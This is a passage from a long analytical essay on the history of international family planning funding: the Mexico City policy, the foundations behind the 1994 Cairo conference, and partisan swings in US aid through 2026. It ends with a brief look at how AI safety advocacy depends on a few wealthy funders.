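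These hearings and the lawsuits also forced USAID to explain its rule. In 1991 the Population Crisis Committee wrote a four-page guide, sponsored by the agency, to what foreign organizations could still do, such as research on abortion and training to treat its complications. The committee had failed to remove the rule, but it could now officially tell clinics that they did not have to do more than the rule required.

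### Changing the name

Three organizations eventually changed names that dated from the years of alarm about population. UNFPA still used the name United Nations Fund for Population Activities in its leaflet *What It Is, What It Does*, from about 1982. It became the United Nations Population Fund in 1987 but kept its initials. The Population Crisis Committee still had that name on the 1991 guide and became Population Action International soon afterward. Zero Population Growth became Population Connection in 2002.

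These dates make it unlikely that the organizations survived because they changed their names. UNFPA's new name did not bring back American money, which returned only with a new president. The Population Crisis Committee survived the whole Reagan period with "crisis" in its name, and Zero Population Growth kept its name for eighteen years after Mexico City. IPPF and the Population Council never changed theirs. The later names do show what the organizations no longer wanted to emphasize.

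### Before and after

| Organization | Early 1980s | About 1988 to 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| IPPF | Budget of about $55 million, with the United States as the largest donor; grants to national family planning associations | $68 million in 1989 without the United States, and about $85 million by the early 1990s with some twenty government donors; the same grants, plus AIDS education and projects for young women |
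| UNFPA | Budget of about $150 million, a quarter of it American; data collection, research, education and contraceptives | Income of at least $172 million in 1988, with no American money until 1993; still working in China |
| Population Council | Support from foundations and USAID; research on population and contraception | Still eligible for USAID grants after signing the rule; still a research organization |
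| Population Crisis Committee | Advocacy aimed at the White House, officials and Congress | Advocacy aimed mainly at Congress and USAID; author of the official guide to the rule |

IPPF and UNFPA probably survived mainly because they had several government donors, and other governments were willing to raise their grants when the American money stopped. Allies in Congress did more for the Population Council, which had signed the American funding conditions and could keep applying to the program whose budget those allies defended.

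IPPF was also helped by providing a service that people used. Its associations in Latin America and the Caribbean ran 745 clinics in 1988 and served more than seven million people a year. Britain and Sweden were funding existing services, which is easier to justify than funding a campaign. IPPF's central grants also covered only about a quarter of the associations' spending worldwide, so a clinic did not necessarily close when the London headquarters cut its budget. But the Population Crisis Committee and the Population Council survived without similar clinic networks.

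Four cases can't establish which of these advantages was necessary, especially since all four organizations survived. FPIA, by contrast, lost its USAID grants and never sought more, although it also supported family planning services and had the same allies in Congress. This suggests that supporting services and having allies in Congress were not enough to keep American money, but it is a single case. Groups that closed would be more informative, though they are less likely to have left accounts and annual reports.

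All four also benefited because most American population aid continued and other governments were already increasing theirs. IPPF had a harder time in 2025, when USAID and UNFPA projects both lost money. It estimated that it would lose $87.2 million between 2025 and 2029, and counted 64 projects cancelled, 42 reduced and 969 staff gone from 34 of its member associations.

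## How the goal changed from fewer births to reproductive health

In the early 1990s the Rockefeller and Ford foundations both talked about what women wanted, but only Ford had given up the goal of lowering birth rates. Rockefeller began in 1988 to describe its population grants as efforts "to enhance reproductive choice in the developing world", but it still paid for much the same things as before, mostly research on reproductive biology and new contraceptives. Ford reopened its population program in 1991 and started paying for work that might not lower birth rates at all.

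### Labels, frames and goals

A movement can adopt a new label for its work without changing the work or the reason for it. It can also adopt a new frame, which is a different account of what the problem is and why the remedy is right. Movements often do this to recruit people whom the old account did not persuade, and it need not change what they ultimately want. A movement has replaced its goal only when it would judge its success by a different result.

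A change of frame can still matter a great deal. Elkind gives the example of a small payment to a poor woman who agrees to use a contraceptive. Family planning officials considered the payment compatible with voluntary choice, but feminists argued that the offer itself was coercive because a poor woman has few other ways to get the money.

The best evidence for telling these changes apart is what an organization pays for and what it counts as success, especially where the old and new goals conflict. Suppose the woman with four children who wants two more has a contraceptive implant and asks a clinic to remove it. Her request is a setback for a funder that wants fewer births, but a prompt and safe removal is a success for one that wants women to be healthy and to decide for themselves. Another useful test is whether a funder would keep working in a country where the birth rate is already low.

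By this test, "reproductive choice" was mostly a new label at the Rockefeller Foundation. Research had shown that many women stopped using contraceptives because of side effects, so offering more methods would probably keep more women using contraception. In 1993 the foundation's stated goal was still to stabilize the world's population, at 10 to 12 billion. Ford wrote in its report for that year that sexual and reproductive health problems exist even in countries with slow or negative population growth. It would have had little reason to mention those countries if it wanted only fewer births.

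USAID took up the new approach but kept the old goal of slowing population growth. Its administrator, Brian Atwood, told the Los Angeles Times during the Cairo conference that girls' education, maternal health care and jobs for poor women were now part of "a much broader approach to the population growth problem". The new programs had about $600 million a year, on top of $585 million for family planning, but Atwood still defended them partly on the grounds that they would likely slow population growth.

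### How the critics organized

Ford's goal changed in stages. In the mid-1970s, after John D. Rockefeller 3rd's 1974 speech calling for more attention to women, Ford's staff were reading research suggesting that women with schooling, income and social standing wanted fewer children and were more likely to use contraception. Ford could therefore pay for women's education and still aim at fewer births. The feminists on its staff cared about women's education and income regardless of the effect on births. Elkind suggests that closing the population program in 1981 may have helped these feminists, because they could then support women's organizations without showing an effect on fertility.

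The Rockefeller Foundation moved more slowly. In an internal memo from 1981, it admitted having trouble "building a concern for women's needs into its male-dominated program activities". Mary Kritz, the population officer who started its research on women's status and fertility, later recalled little internal support for the work, and the foundation justified the research as a way to make family planning more acceptable.

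Outside the foundations, women's health advocates objected to how programs treated the people they served. When India rejected a supply of birth control pills because their high estrogen content raised the risk of blood clots, USAID sent the pills to Nepal. Advocates also collected reports of poor medical care and of women who had not understood what they had agreed to. As with the Dalkon Shield, defenders of the programs replied that the benefits of contraception were much greater than the risks.

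These advocates lived in many countries and had few ways to meet until the United Nations held three world conferences on women, in Mexico City in 1975, Copenhagen in 1980 and Nairobi in 1985. According to Elkind, the text that governments agreed on in 1975 treated women as people who should benefit from development. In 1980 governments agreed that women should help plan it, and called for statistics on matters such as unpaid work. By 1985 they accepted that women should define and defend their own interests.

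Advocates also learned at the conferences how delegates draft and amend a UN document. They used this skill at the 1984 population conference, where delegates from Australia and Zimbabwe got the passage on women's status moved from a subsection to its own section near the front.

The American rule on abortion gave women's groups a common opponent that year. Some had worried mainly about governments forcing women to have fewer children, and others about governments keeping women from getting contraception or a safe abortion. They could oppose both on the same ground, that the decision belonged to the woman. In Nairobi a year later, feminists from several countries drafted the first UN statement identifying women's control over their own fertility as the basis of their other rights. The American rule probably sped up an alliance that was already forming, since women's groups had been meeting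 at UN conferences for nine years.

### The funders divide

Ford called its new program Reproductive Health and Population and hired José Barzelatto to run it. Barzelatto, a Chilean endocrinologist from the World Health Organization, had long argued that women's health depended on their rights and status. The program funded women's participation in policymaking, public debate about ethics and law, and research on the social causes of poor reproductive health.

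The MacArthur Foundation, which had started its population program only around 1988, agreed with Ford. Its president, Adele Simmons, wrote that the foundation had chosen to emphasize women's health and status over the distribution of family planning. Carmen Barroso, who ran the program, had been active in the international women's movement. One grant gave a Brazilian group $446,200 for a video project, a telephone hotline where teenagers could ask about sex, and teaching about equality between men and women.

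The Rockefeller Foundation took the other side. In 1991 it hired Steven Sinding, who had run USAID's population office when the Reagan administration announced the abortion rule. He had then spent four years in Kenya without following the debate. Soon after joining the foundation, he heard feminists criticize population policy at a Ford conference and, he recalled, "sat there with my mouth hanging open".

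Sinding thought the critics had greatly overstated their case, but he accepted that quotas for field workers in India, Indonesia, Bangladesh and China had led to disrespectful treatment of women. He looked for a compromise. About 120 million women in developing countries wanted to use contraception but did not, because they knew too little about it, feared side effects or faced disapproval at home. Research suggested that if programs served these women, birth rates would fall by more than the official targets required, so governments could drop the targets.

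In late 1992 Sinding agreed to fund a large IPPF meeting on condition that IPPF let him present this idea. The audience did not like it. He was offering to give up targets, but he still believed that family planning was the main way to lower birth rates and help poor countries develop. The feminists also wanted education, income and legal rights for women, regardless of the effect on the birth rate.

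### The campaign for Cairo

Advocates on both sides knew that the next UN population conference, planned for Cairo in September 1994, would guide policy and aid for twenty years. The UN environment conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 had alarmed the women's health groups. Some feminists there opposed all artificial contraception, which aligned them with the Vatican, and many environmentalists sided with the family planners.

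Joan Dunlop and Adrienne Germain, who had written Rockefeller's 1974 speech, now ran the International Women's Health Coalition in New York. Dunlop had taken the job in 1984 only after Ford and the Hewlett Foundation informally promised substantial money that she could spend as she saw fit. Such grants allowed the coalition to bring nearly two dozen women from five continents to London within three months of the environment conference. The women drafted a declaration on population policy and sent it around for comment.

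In January 1994 the coalition and a Brazilian group, CEPIA, held a larger meeting in Rio, with 215 women from 79 countries. After five days of fierce argument they agreed on a platform of 21 points. The first seven dealt with economic matters such as foreign debt and the terms of trade, and did not mention contraception. The women rejected the claim that poor countries had to lower their birth rates before they could develop. They also opposed Norplant, the contraceptive implant that the Rockefeller Foundation had helped develop.

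Elkind's study of 8,103 grants is the most detailed account of what the foundations did for this campaign. She collected the published grant lists of Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Hewlett and Packard, which cover 2,674 recipients and nearly $1.9 billion. She coded each grant by hand for more than 150 characteristics, including its purpose, whereas most earlier researchers had looked only at who received the money. She also interviewed 23 former staff and presidents, and read the foundations' annual reports, oral histories and some of Hewlett's grant files.

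Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller gave 83 grants directly related to the Cairo conference between 1992 and 1994, totaling $8.8 million, or about 7 percent of their population spending in those years. The table gives Elkind's figures. The "largest use" column shows the share of each foundation's conference money that went to grants including that use, and a grant could have several uses.

| Foundation | Grants for Cairo | $ million | Share of its population grants | Largest use | What it wanted |
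|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 32 | 5.5 | 9% | Meetings and networks, 78% | Women's groups able to shape the agreement |
| MacArthur | 21 | 1.5 | 4% | Meetings and networks, 60% | The same, especially for women in poor countries |
| Rockefeller | 30 | 1.8 | 6% | Policy work, 78% | Governments still concerned about population growth |

Ford gave seven grants totaling $2.2 million to the New York coalition and CEPIA, which used part of the money to pay for smaller groups to attend. Ford also paid for thirty theologians and religious representatives to review the draft agreement, so that delegates could cite religious authorities against the Vatican. MacArthur trained activists in UN procedure and journalists in how to cover the issue. The largest Rockefeller Foundation grant of this kind that Elkind describes was $500,000 for an independent commission to review population policies and report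 to the conference. But the foundation also paid for some feminist groups to prepare for Cairo, including one of the groups that led the campaign.

The foundations' most important help may have cost them very little. Nafis Sadik, the head of UNFPA and secretary-general of the conference, planned to hold the forum for private organizations at a different time and place from the official meeting. Barroso invited her to meet the main funders and women's groups. She might normally have sent a deputy, but Sinding, an old friend, asked her to come. The foundation officials told her it would be a terrible mistake to keep the groups away from the governments, and she changed the plan.

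More than 4,000 people from 1,700 organizations went to Cairo, and some women from the campaign sat on their governments' delegations. Governments later asked Sadik how she had persuaded them to accept the passage that called unsafe abortion a public health problem. She answered that members of these organizations had been on their delegations. Sinding complained that the governments had negotiated with private organizations instead of with each other, although he had helped let the organizations in.

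The feminists therefore won partly the same way the population controllers had in the 1960s, through a few sympathetic foundations and a personal introduction to the official in charge. Unlike the population controllers, they also had women's organizations in dozens of countries that could lobby their own governments.

### What Elkind's study cannot show

Elkind concludes that foundations' support at critical moments was instrumental to the movement's success, though they were not its most important actors. Her evidence is strongest on the meeting with Sadik. Sinding, who opposed the feminists' frame, described the foundations' role much as their allies did, and Sadik confirmed how much the organizations had mattered.

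The grant data are weaker evidence of influence. They record what the foundations said they were paying for, and grantees can change their plans after the money arrives. Elkind reasonably argues that large errors would have obscured the strong patterns she found, but those patterns describe the funders' intentions. She also did not compare the Cairo campaign with a similar one that failed or had no foundation money. So the data cannot show whether the women's groups would have won with half the money or none.

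She interviewed mostly program staff, some of them members of the movement, roughly fifteen years later. Almost all the board members she approached refused or did not reply. People who worked on a successful campaign tend to remember their own part in it.

She finds that Rockefeller, Hewlett and Packard resisted the new frame but still helped to establish it. When the Rockefeller Foundation paid for better care in clinics, for example, it confirmed that care had been poor. This is plausible, but if grants from both supporters and opponents count as help for the movement, it is hard to say what kind of grant would have counted against her conclusion. Sinding's failed compromise is her best evidence that there was a limit to what funders could do.

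### What the delegates kept, dropped and left in dispute

In Cairo, 179 governments agreed that population programs should be based on women's health and rights. They recognized people's right to safe, affordable contraception of their choice, and to make decisions about having children without discrimination, coercion or violence. They also called for laws against early marriage and job discrimination. According to Lasher's *U.S. Population Policy Since the Cairo Conference*, this was the first UN population agreement that no delegation rejected as a whole. Women's groups were pleased with it, and the Vatican could claim to have prevented a worldwide right to abortion.

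Most of the old movement's practical work continued. Governments promised universal access to family planning and other reproductive health services by 2015. USAID kept supplying contraceptives and paying for surveys, but it merged the management of its population and health programs and renamed its population officers "population, health and nutrition" officers. Most of the movement had officially supported voluntary choice all along, but feminists now asked for more than the absence of force, including full information and respectful care.

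The delegates dropped demographic targets for services, so governments were no longer supposed to tell clinics or field workers how many people to recruit. Senderowicz and Nandagiri argue that targets have since returned in another form. Family Planning 2020, an initiative largely funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, aimed to add 120 million users of modern contraceptives in the world's poorest countries by 2020. The initiative described this goal in terms of rights and rejected population control.

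A count of contraceptive users differs from a target for births because it could include women who needed no persuading. But under such a count, a clinic gets no credit for removing an implant. Researchers in one unnamed participating country linked the pursuit of additional users to pressure on women and even coercion. Other researchers found that women in countries such as Ghana and Kenya had difficulty getting implants removed. These are a few studies, and clinics can have other reasons for refusing, such as a lack of trained staff. But the studies describe a case in which the old goal of fewer births conflicts with the new goal of reproductive health.

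The claim that population growth harms development remained in dispute. The women in Rio had denied that lower birth rates must come first, but section 3.14 of the Cairo agreement still described how slower population growth helps countries reduce poverty and protect the environment. The Clinton administration, which had supported the women's groups, also believed this. Lasher points out that it revived economic and security arguments that the Reagan and Bush administrations had largely abandoned. In its 1997 strategic plan, three years after Cairo, the State Department called stabilizing population growth "vital to U.S. interests" and listed women's rights and health among the ways to achieve it.

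Elkind writes that the Cairo agreement addressed nearly all of the positions in the Rio platform. Some feminists from poor countries were angry about what it left out, and they blamed the movement's leaders for not fighting to change economic policy, the subject of the platform's first seven points.

### The dispute over the alliance

The demographers Dennis Hodgson and Susan Cotts Watkins called the feminists and population controllers at Cairo "strange bedmates". In the bargain they described, the population controllers gave up coercion, and the feminists accepted that governments could still hope for fewer births as long as all contraceptive use was voluntary.

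Supporters of the bargain can argue that it rescued the field. The economic case for population control had become doubtful, and an American president had rejected it. Women's health and rights gave governments a reason to pay for the same clinics even if population growth did no economic harm. The demographer Rachel Robinson, quoted by Senderowicz and Nandagiri, writes that population controllers got a more acceptable way to express their goal of fewer births, while feminists kept a connection to the population establishment. The two groups also had a common opponent in the Vatican.

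American funding had already risen by about 25 percent in the two years before Cairo, mainly because voters had elected Bill Clinton, so the alliance doesn't explain the recovery. Funding reached a record $547 million in fiscal 1995, before Congress cut it by about a third for 1996.

Many family planners thought the bargain had left the field without a purpose. They had warned that governments would pay enough only if they feared a catastrophe, and that women who still could not get contraceptives would suffer when attention moved elsewhere. Sinding, then head of IPPF, made a similar argument ten years after Cairo. El Feki (2004), in *The Birth of Reproductive Health*, reports his view that when the conference shifted the focus from the population crisis to women's health and rights, the field lost its "demographic rationale" and, as a result, its funding.

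The figures partly support this. The Cairo agreement asked donor countries for $6.1 billion a year by 2005. Lasher gives a total of $2 billion for 1995, and El Feki puts donors' contributions in 2003 at $2.3 billion. The two counts may differ in what they cover, but they suggest that donor money barely kept up with inflation. By 2003 about half of all spending in the field went to HIV and AIDS, so donors were probably giving less for everything else.

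It is much less clear whether the new frame caused this. The number of people infected with HIV had almost doubled since Cairo, to 38 million, and donors would have had to respond to that under any frame. Rich countries were also breaking their promises on foreign aid in general. The United States fits Sinding's argument poorly, because its government dropped the demographic rationale in 1984 and Congress kept paying similar amounts for another decade. When Congress made its large cut, the State Department was still warning about population growth, and the program's main opponents objected to abortion.

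El Feki gives better evidence that the change had a drawback. She describes how governments left universal access to reproductive health out of the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's development targets from 2000, and attributes this largely to political nervousness. Religious conservatives could oppose reproductive health because of what it implied about sex and abortion, and they would have had less to object to in an argument about economic growth.

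Senderowicz and Nandagiri think that feminists lost more from the alliance than the population movement did. They accept that it brought the feminist movement visibility, status and money, but conclude that it weakened the movement by letting organizations use feminist language while pursuing fewer births. They compared the aims of four organizations, two from the population side and two founded by feminists or family planners, and found that the differences had almost disappeared. They add that the alliance makes it hard to criticize a family planning program without sounding opposed to contraception.

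Senderowicz and Nandagiri's main case is a project around Lake Victoria in Uganda and Kenya from 2011 to 2017, which combined family planning with better fisheries management. Its organizers blamed the shrinking fish supply partly on population growth. Senderowicz and Nandagiri object that the organizers ignored fertilizer runoff, industrial pollution and invasive water hyacinth, and so treated poor women's pregnancies as the cause. One funder was the MacArthur Foundation, which before the 1994 Cairo conference had put women's health and status ahead of distributing contraceptives.

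The project shows that some people who now spoke about women's empowerment still used the old reasoning. It doesn't show how common this was, because the two critics chose it to illustrate their argument rather than reviewing the field systematically. It also can't show that feminists would have done better alone. Without the population establishment, they would probably have kept a clearer message, but they might have lost Sinding's introduction to Sadik and much of the money for clinics.

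In 1997 Hodgson and Watkins predicted that the alliance would probably not last into the next century. It still existed in 2025, probably because both sides wanted the same clinics to stay open, and because millions of women wanted contraceptives whatever the funders' reasons for supplying them.

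## How access came to depend on which party governs

President Clinton had lifted the abortion rule and resumed payments to UNFPA, but two months after the Cairo conference, American voters gave Republicans control of both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years. From then on, the family planners could count on Democratic presidents but increasingly not on anyone else.

Partisan alignment means that support for a cause follows party lines, so its access depends on which party wins elections. A movement can face strong opposition that doesn't follow party lines. When the Catholic bishops opposed government birth control programs, Eisenhower, a Republican, and Kennedy, a Democrat, both turned Draper down. Supporting birth control could hurt a politician in either party. In 1950 Prescott Bush, a Republican who had been treasurer of Planned Parenthood's first national fundraising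 campaign, lost a Senate race in Connecticut by several hundred votes out of nearly a million. According to PAI, a newspaper columnist had revealed his support for the group on the Sunday before the election.

Neither party had settled its position, so advocates could seek allies in both, and a change of president didn't undo their gains. The program that began under Johnson grew under Nixon. Senator Fulbright, who protected its budget, and Representative Passman, whom Ravenholt blamed for cutting it, were both Democrats.

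### George H. W. Bush

Prescott Bush's son George took up the cause as a Texas congressman from 1967 to 1971. He was the lead Republican sponsor of the 1970 domestic family planning law and chaired a Republican task force on population and the earth's resources. Some colleagues nicknamed him "Rubbers". As ambassador to the United Nations, he wrote the foreword to a 1973 history of American population aid and praised the UN's leadership of the field in it.

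Bush then served for eight years as Reagan's vice president, in a party whose platform had opposed abortion since 1980. As president, he kept the Mexico City policy and refused to fund UNFPA. In 1989 Congress included $15 million for UNFPA in a $14 billion foreign aid bill, and Bush vetoed the bill because of that provision. Congress removed it, and he quickly signed the rest.

PAI thinks Bush changed his position because his party had changed its own and he wanted to be president. This is plausible, though his decision hurt PAI, which offers no explanation from Bush. The change was narrower than the veto suggests. Bush still requested about $250 million to $300 million a year for family planning abroad, and Congress increased every request, sometimes substantially. He objected to abortion and to UNFPA's work in China, and both objections are compatible with wanting women to have contraceptives.

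But Republican leaders now treated those objections as a test of loyalty, and Bush applied them to his own domestic program. In 1991 he vetoed a spending bill that would have blocked, for a year, a rule against abortion counseling in clinics funded by the 1970 law. In the House, 53 Republicans voted with the Democrats to override him, but the override fell a dozen votes short. So the president's position already followed party, but many Republicans in Congress still voted against it.

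### Money by the month

In July 1994 the Senate rejected, by 58 votes to 42, an attempt by Jesse Helms to bring the rule back by law. Eight Republicans voted against him. Republicans won control of Congress that November, and in 1995 Representative Christopher Smith led the House Republicans in trying again. His side won all seven House votes on the rule and lost both Senate votes.

The deadlock held up the foreign aid bill for months and contributed to two government shutdowns. House Republicans did not get the rule, but in January 1996 they won a cut in funding for family planning abroad to $356 million for fiscal 1996, 35 percent less than the year before. Congress also made USAID wait for months and then release the money in small monthly portions, a procedure known as "metering".

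Mark Hatfield, the Republican chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee, calculated that these conditions made the 35 percent cut effectively an 85 percent cut. Hatfield opposed abortion and thought voluntary family planning was the most effective way to reduce it. That spring he tried to remove the conditions, but he gave up when House leaders refused and a third government shutdown threatened.

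The next year's law set the fiscal 1997 budget at $385 million but metered its release. USAID could spend none of the money until 1 March 1997, five months into the year, and could then release 8 percent a month, or about $31 million. If either chamber voted against the president's finding that the delay was harming the program, the start would move to 1 July. The House approved the earlier date, 220 to 209. A March start let USAID release about $216 million before the fiscal year ended on 30 September, while a July start would have allowed about $92 million. The official budget was the same either way, so an association in Kenya could not have told from the annual figure how much money it would receive that year.

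The movement's allies also had other priorities. In November 1999 the Clinton administration wanted nearly $1 billion to pay the country's overdue debt to the United Nations, and Republican leaders would agree only if the president accepted a modified version of the abortion rule. He signed it into law for one year. He used his power under the law to exempt groups that received up to $15 million in total, which triggered a transfer of $12.5 million from family planning to child survival programs.

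In 2000 the White House threatened to veto any bill that contained the rule. The negotiators dropped the rule, raised the budget to as much as $425 million, and held the money back until 15 February 2001 so that the next president could set the conditions. George W. Bush restored the rule on his third day in office.

### Every change since 1993

KFF's *The Mexico City Policy* (2017), an explainer updated in February 2026, reports that the rule has been in effect for 23 of 42 years. The table takes the rule's dates from it. The last column relies on PAI, KFF's *U.S. Funding for International Family Planning & Reproductive Health* and a fact sheet from Population Connection, formerly Zero Population Growth.

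| Date | President | Mexico City policy | American money for UNFPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 1993 | Clinton, Democrat | Ends | Resumes; none in 1999 |
| November 1999 | Clinton | Returns by law, in modified form, for fiscal 2000 | Resumes in 2000 |
| 22 January 2001 | George W. Bush, Republican | Returns; from 2003 also covers the State Department's family planning money | One payment of $21.5 million, then stops |
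| 23 January 2009 | Obama, Democrat | Ends | Resumes |
| 23 January 2017 | Trump, Republican | Returns; widens that May to most global health aid | Stops |
| 28 January 2021 | Biden, Democrat | Ends | Resumes |
| 24 January 2025 | Trump | Returns | Stops |
| 27 January 2026 | Trump | Widens to most non-military aid | None |

Every president who changed the rule on taking office did so within nine days. None needed Congress to approve the change, and no new evidence about family planning had appeared in that time.

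Each time Republicans have retaken the White House since 2001, they have applied the Mexico City policy to more foreign aid. KFF estimates that the policy covered $300 million to $500 million under Reagan and the first Bush, and $400 million to $600 million under the second Bush, who exempted HIV programs. The 2017 version included HIV, malaria and child health programs, and covered $7.3 billion. The 2026 version covers as much as $39.8 billion.

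The latest version, set out in the State Department's *Protecting Life in Foreign Assistance* (2026) and two companion rules, took effect on 26 February. It covers American organizations and international bodies as well as foreign private groups, and the State Department can choose to apply it to foreign governments, which Reagan's officials had exempted. It also ends the exception that let counselors tell women who had already decided on a legal abortion where to get one. The companion rules forbid the promotion of what the administration calls "gender ideology" and "discriminatory equity ideology".

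A rule that began with family planning clinics now affects people who clear land mines. Norwegian People's Aid refused the new terms after failing to get a waiver for Southeast Asia. Truthout's *Trump’s Anti-DEI Agenda Threatens to Slash Land Mine Disposal Efforts Globally* reports that the group gave up about $42 million, roughly 40 percent of its budget for clearing mines and bombs in 20 countries, and expects to cut 1,700 jobs.

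### Planning around an election

The rules would have changed twice during a five-year project that began in the autumn of 2016. Until January 2017, its managers could have offered abortion counseling with other donors' money. They would then have had to stop if they wanted new American funds, and could have started again in 2021. It makes little sense to hire and train counselors for a service that the next president may forbid, so a cautious manager might keep following the restrictions even in years when no rule requires it.

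Government auditors cited by KFF found that between May 2017 and September 2018 organizations that refused the rule's terms turned down American health money in 54 cases, worth $153 million. The sum is small beside the billions the rule covered, but more than two-thirds of the refusals by subcontractors involved money meant for Africa, and a clinic may have no other donor nearby. A 2020 State Department review found that services sometimes lapsed, although officials had tried to find replacements. KFF's survey of the research also lists higher abortion rates and lower contraceptive use among the rule's reported effects.

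The promise not to fund other groups that provide abortions can also disrupt other governments' plans, because it now covers money from any source, for any purpose. Suppose the Netherlands funds a network of local clinics through an organization that has accepted the American terms. The organization has to drop the clinics that provide abortions or give up its American grant. If it drops them, the Dutch government has to find someone else to distribute its money to those clinics.

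UNFPA faces uncertainty about its American funding whenever the White House changes parties. This probably damages the agency's long-term planning, as Population Connection says, though the American share had become small enough for UNFPA to survive without it. In every Congress since 2019, Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, has introduced a bill to guarantee the contribution, but the House has never voted on it.

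### Fourteen years at the same figure

By the 2010s the program's budget looked safe. Congress gave it about $607.5 million a year for 14 years. Planned spending varied slightly more, from $607.5 million to $638.5 million between 2012 and 2016, according to KFF. President Trump requested no money for the program in his first budget, for fiscal 2018, but it survived. The closest precedent was in 1981, when Reagan's budget office proposed eliminating the money and career officials defeated the proposal before it reached Congress.

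The figure stayed the same because neither side could change it. In most years since 2011, House Republicans have proposed cutting the budget and writing the abortion rule into law, while senators on the appropriations committee have proposed increasing the budget and permanently ending the rule. Negotiators have settled on roughly the previous year's terms. Population Connection calculates that by the end the budget was worth 45 percent less than in 1995, after adjusting for inflation. Over three decades, the number of women of reproductive age in low- and middle-income countries had grown by more than 525 million.

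Republican support was disappearing while this number stayed stable. In 1999, 79 Republicans, more than a third of the party's House members, voted against a proposal to abolish the funding. In 2019 all 186 House Republicans present voted to remove the guaranteed minimum for family planning from the budget. The votes aren't quite comparable, since a member might oppose abolishing a program and still not want to guarantee it a sum, but the shift is too large for that difference to explain. By 2022 PAI found no supportive Republicans left in the House and only two in the Senate, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski. It says that moderates had retired or lost their seats to Democrats, and that anyone who hoped to chair a committee had to vote with the party.

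The movement was left with the support of one party, which could take it for granted. In 2021 Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and the House passed a permanent repeal of the abortion rule. During the final negotiations Senate Republicans insisted on dropping the repeal, and the Democrats agreed in exchange for things they wanted more.

### The end of the program

After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration dismantled USAID and moved what remained, without the family planning projects, into the State Department. At a hearing that May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was asked about the family planning money that Congress had provided and said, "We're not going to be in that business globally" (Michigan Public, 2026). By July the administration and congressional Republicans had cancelled as much as half a billion dollars of that money,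 according to PAI's *We Didn't Start the Fire*. The State Department announced that it would burn $9.7 million worth of contraceptives stored in a Belgian warehouse, although UN agencies and private groups had offered to buy or distribute them.

Partisan alignment can't fully explain the cancellation. Three earlier Republican presidents had kept the program, and the second Trump administration was attacking foreign aid in general. But PAI notes that most other global health programs were spared. Family planning had no Republicans left in the House to defend it, so it was one of the easiest programs to remove.

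KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Family Planning in 2025* puts American spending that year at $24 million, down from an average of almost $600 million. Total funding from donor governments fell by 43 percent, from $1.36 billion to $775 million, the lowest since KFF began tracking it in 2012. After 1985, Britain, Japan and other governments raised their grants to replace American money, but in 2025 only Norway gave more, while the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain gave less.

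Congress, still under Republican control, then provided the usual $607.5 million for family planning abroad for 2026. The administration left family planning out of its global health strategy, and ProPublica reported that the State Department had made little effort to spend the money. According to UA.News' *Global family planning funding falls by record 43%* (2026), which relays a CNN report, officials planned to redirect or withhold nearly all of the money.

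A president can cancel spending that Congress has approved without winning a vote. The law lets him propose the cancellation and gives Congress 45 legislative days to respond. If he makes the proposal just before the fiscal year ends, the money can expire before Congress acts. The administration cancelled $4.9 billion of foreign aid this way in 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*. The Supreme Court let the cancellation go ahead without finally deciding whether it was legal. The administration used the tactic again in September 2026, but the programs CBS listed did not include family planning, so the fate of that year's family planning money was still undecided.

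Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The Center for Global Development's *If the New Congress Restores US Aid Levels* (2026) predicts that they will have more room to raise aid budgets and to oversee how officials spend the money. Oversight matters more here, because the previous Congress approved the usual sum and the Trump administration, which will be in office until January 2029, did not spend it.

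## How far AI safety advocacy depends on elites

The same elections sent two architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, to the House of Representatives. Both had help from Public First, a political funding group that favors stricter AI regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). One of its committees, Public First Action, had raised $80 million before the election, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of it came from the AI company Anthropic. AI safety advocates therefore succeeded partly with money from a company they want the government to regulate.

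Most of the movement's other money comes from a few very rich people. Advocates reach officials mainly through trained specialists and well-known researchers, and they have few members who would vote or march if they lost that access.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives far more than anyone else. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table uses estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund updated on 1 November.

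| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | More than a dozen donors in several countries |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
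| Eight smaller or less documented funders | 62 | 238 | Various |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

By Manifund's figures, Coefficient provided 72 percent of the money in 2025, and its share will fall to 54 percent in 2026 if every funder gives what Manifund expects. Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses, and it counts some money twice because one funder passes it to another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient also includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Without that money, Coefficient's share was about 67 percent. But Coefficient's public database omits some large grants, and Moskovitz also gives through other channels. He is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

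Coefficient Giving has called its share of AI safety philanthropy "concentrated" and invited other donors to correct its "blind spots". Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source, so a new dollar from elsewhere can let them accept another dollar from Coefficient. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that the number of funders matters less than how heavily grantees rely on the largest. For example, a nonprofit that gets $2 million a year from Coefficient and $100,000 from each of five other donors would lose 80 percent of its budget if Coefficient left.

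The AI safety movement has lost one large patron. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, along with its charitable Future Fund. Nonprofits did not receive promised grants they had counted on, and some had to give money back.

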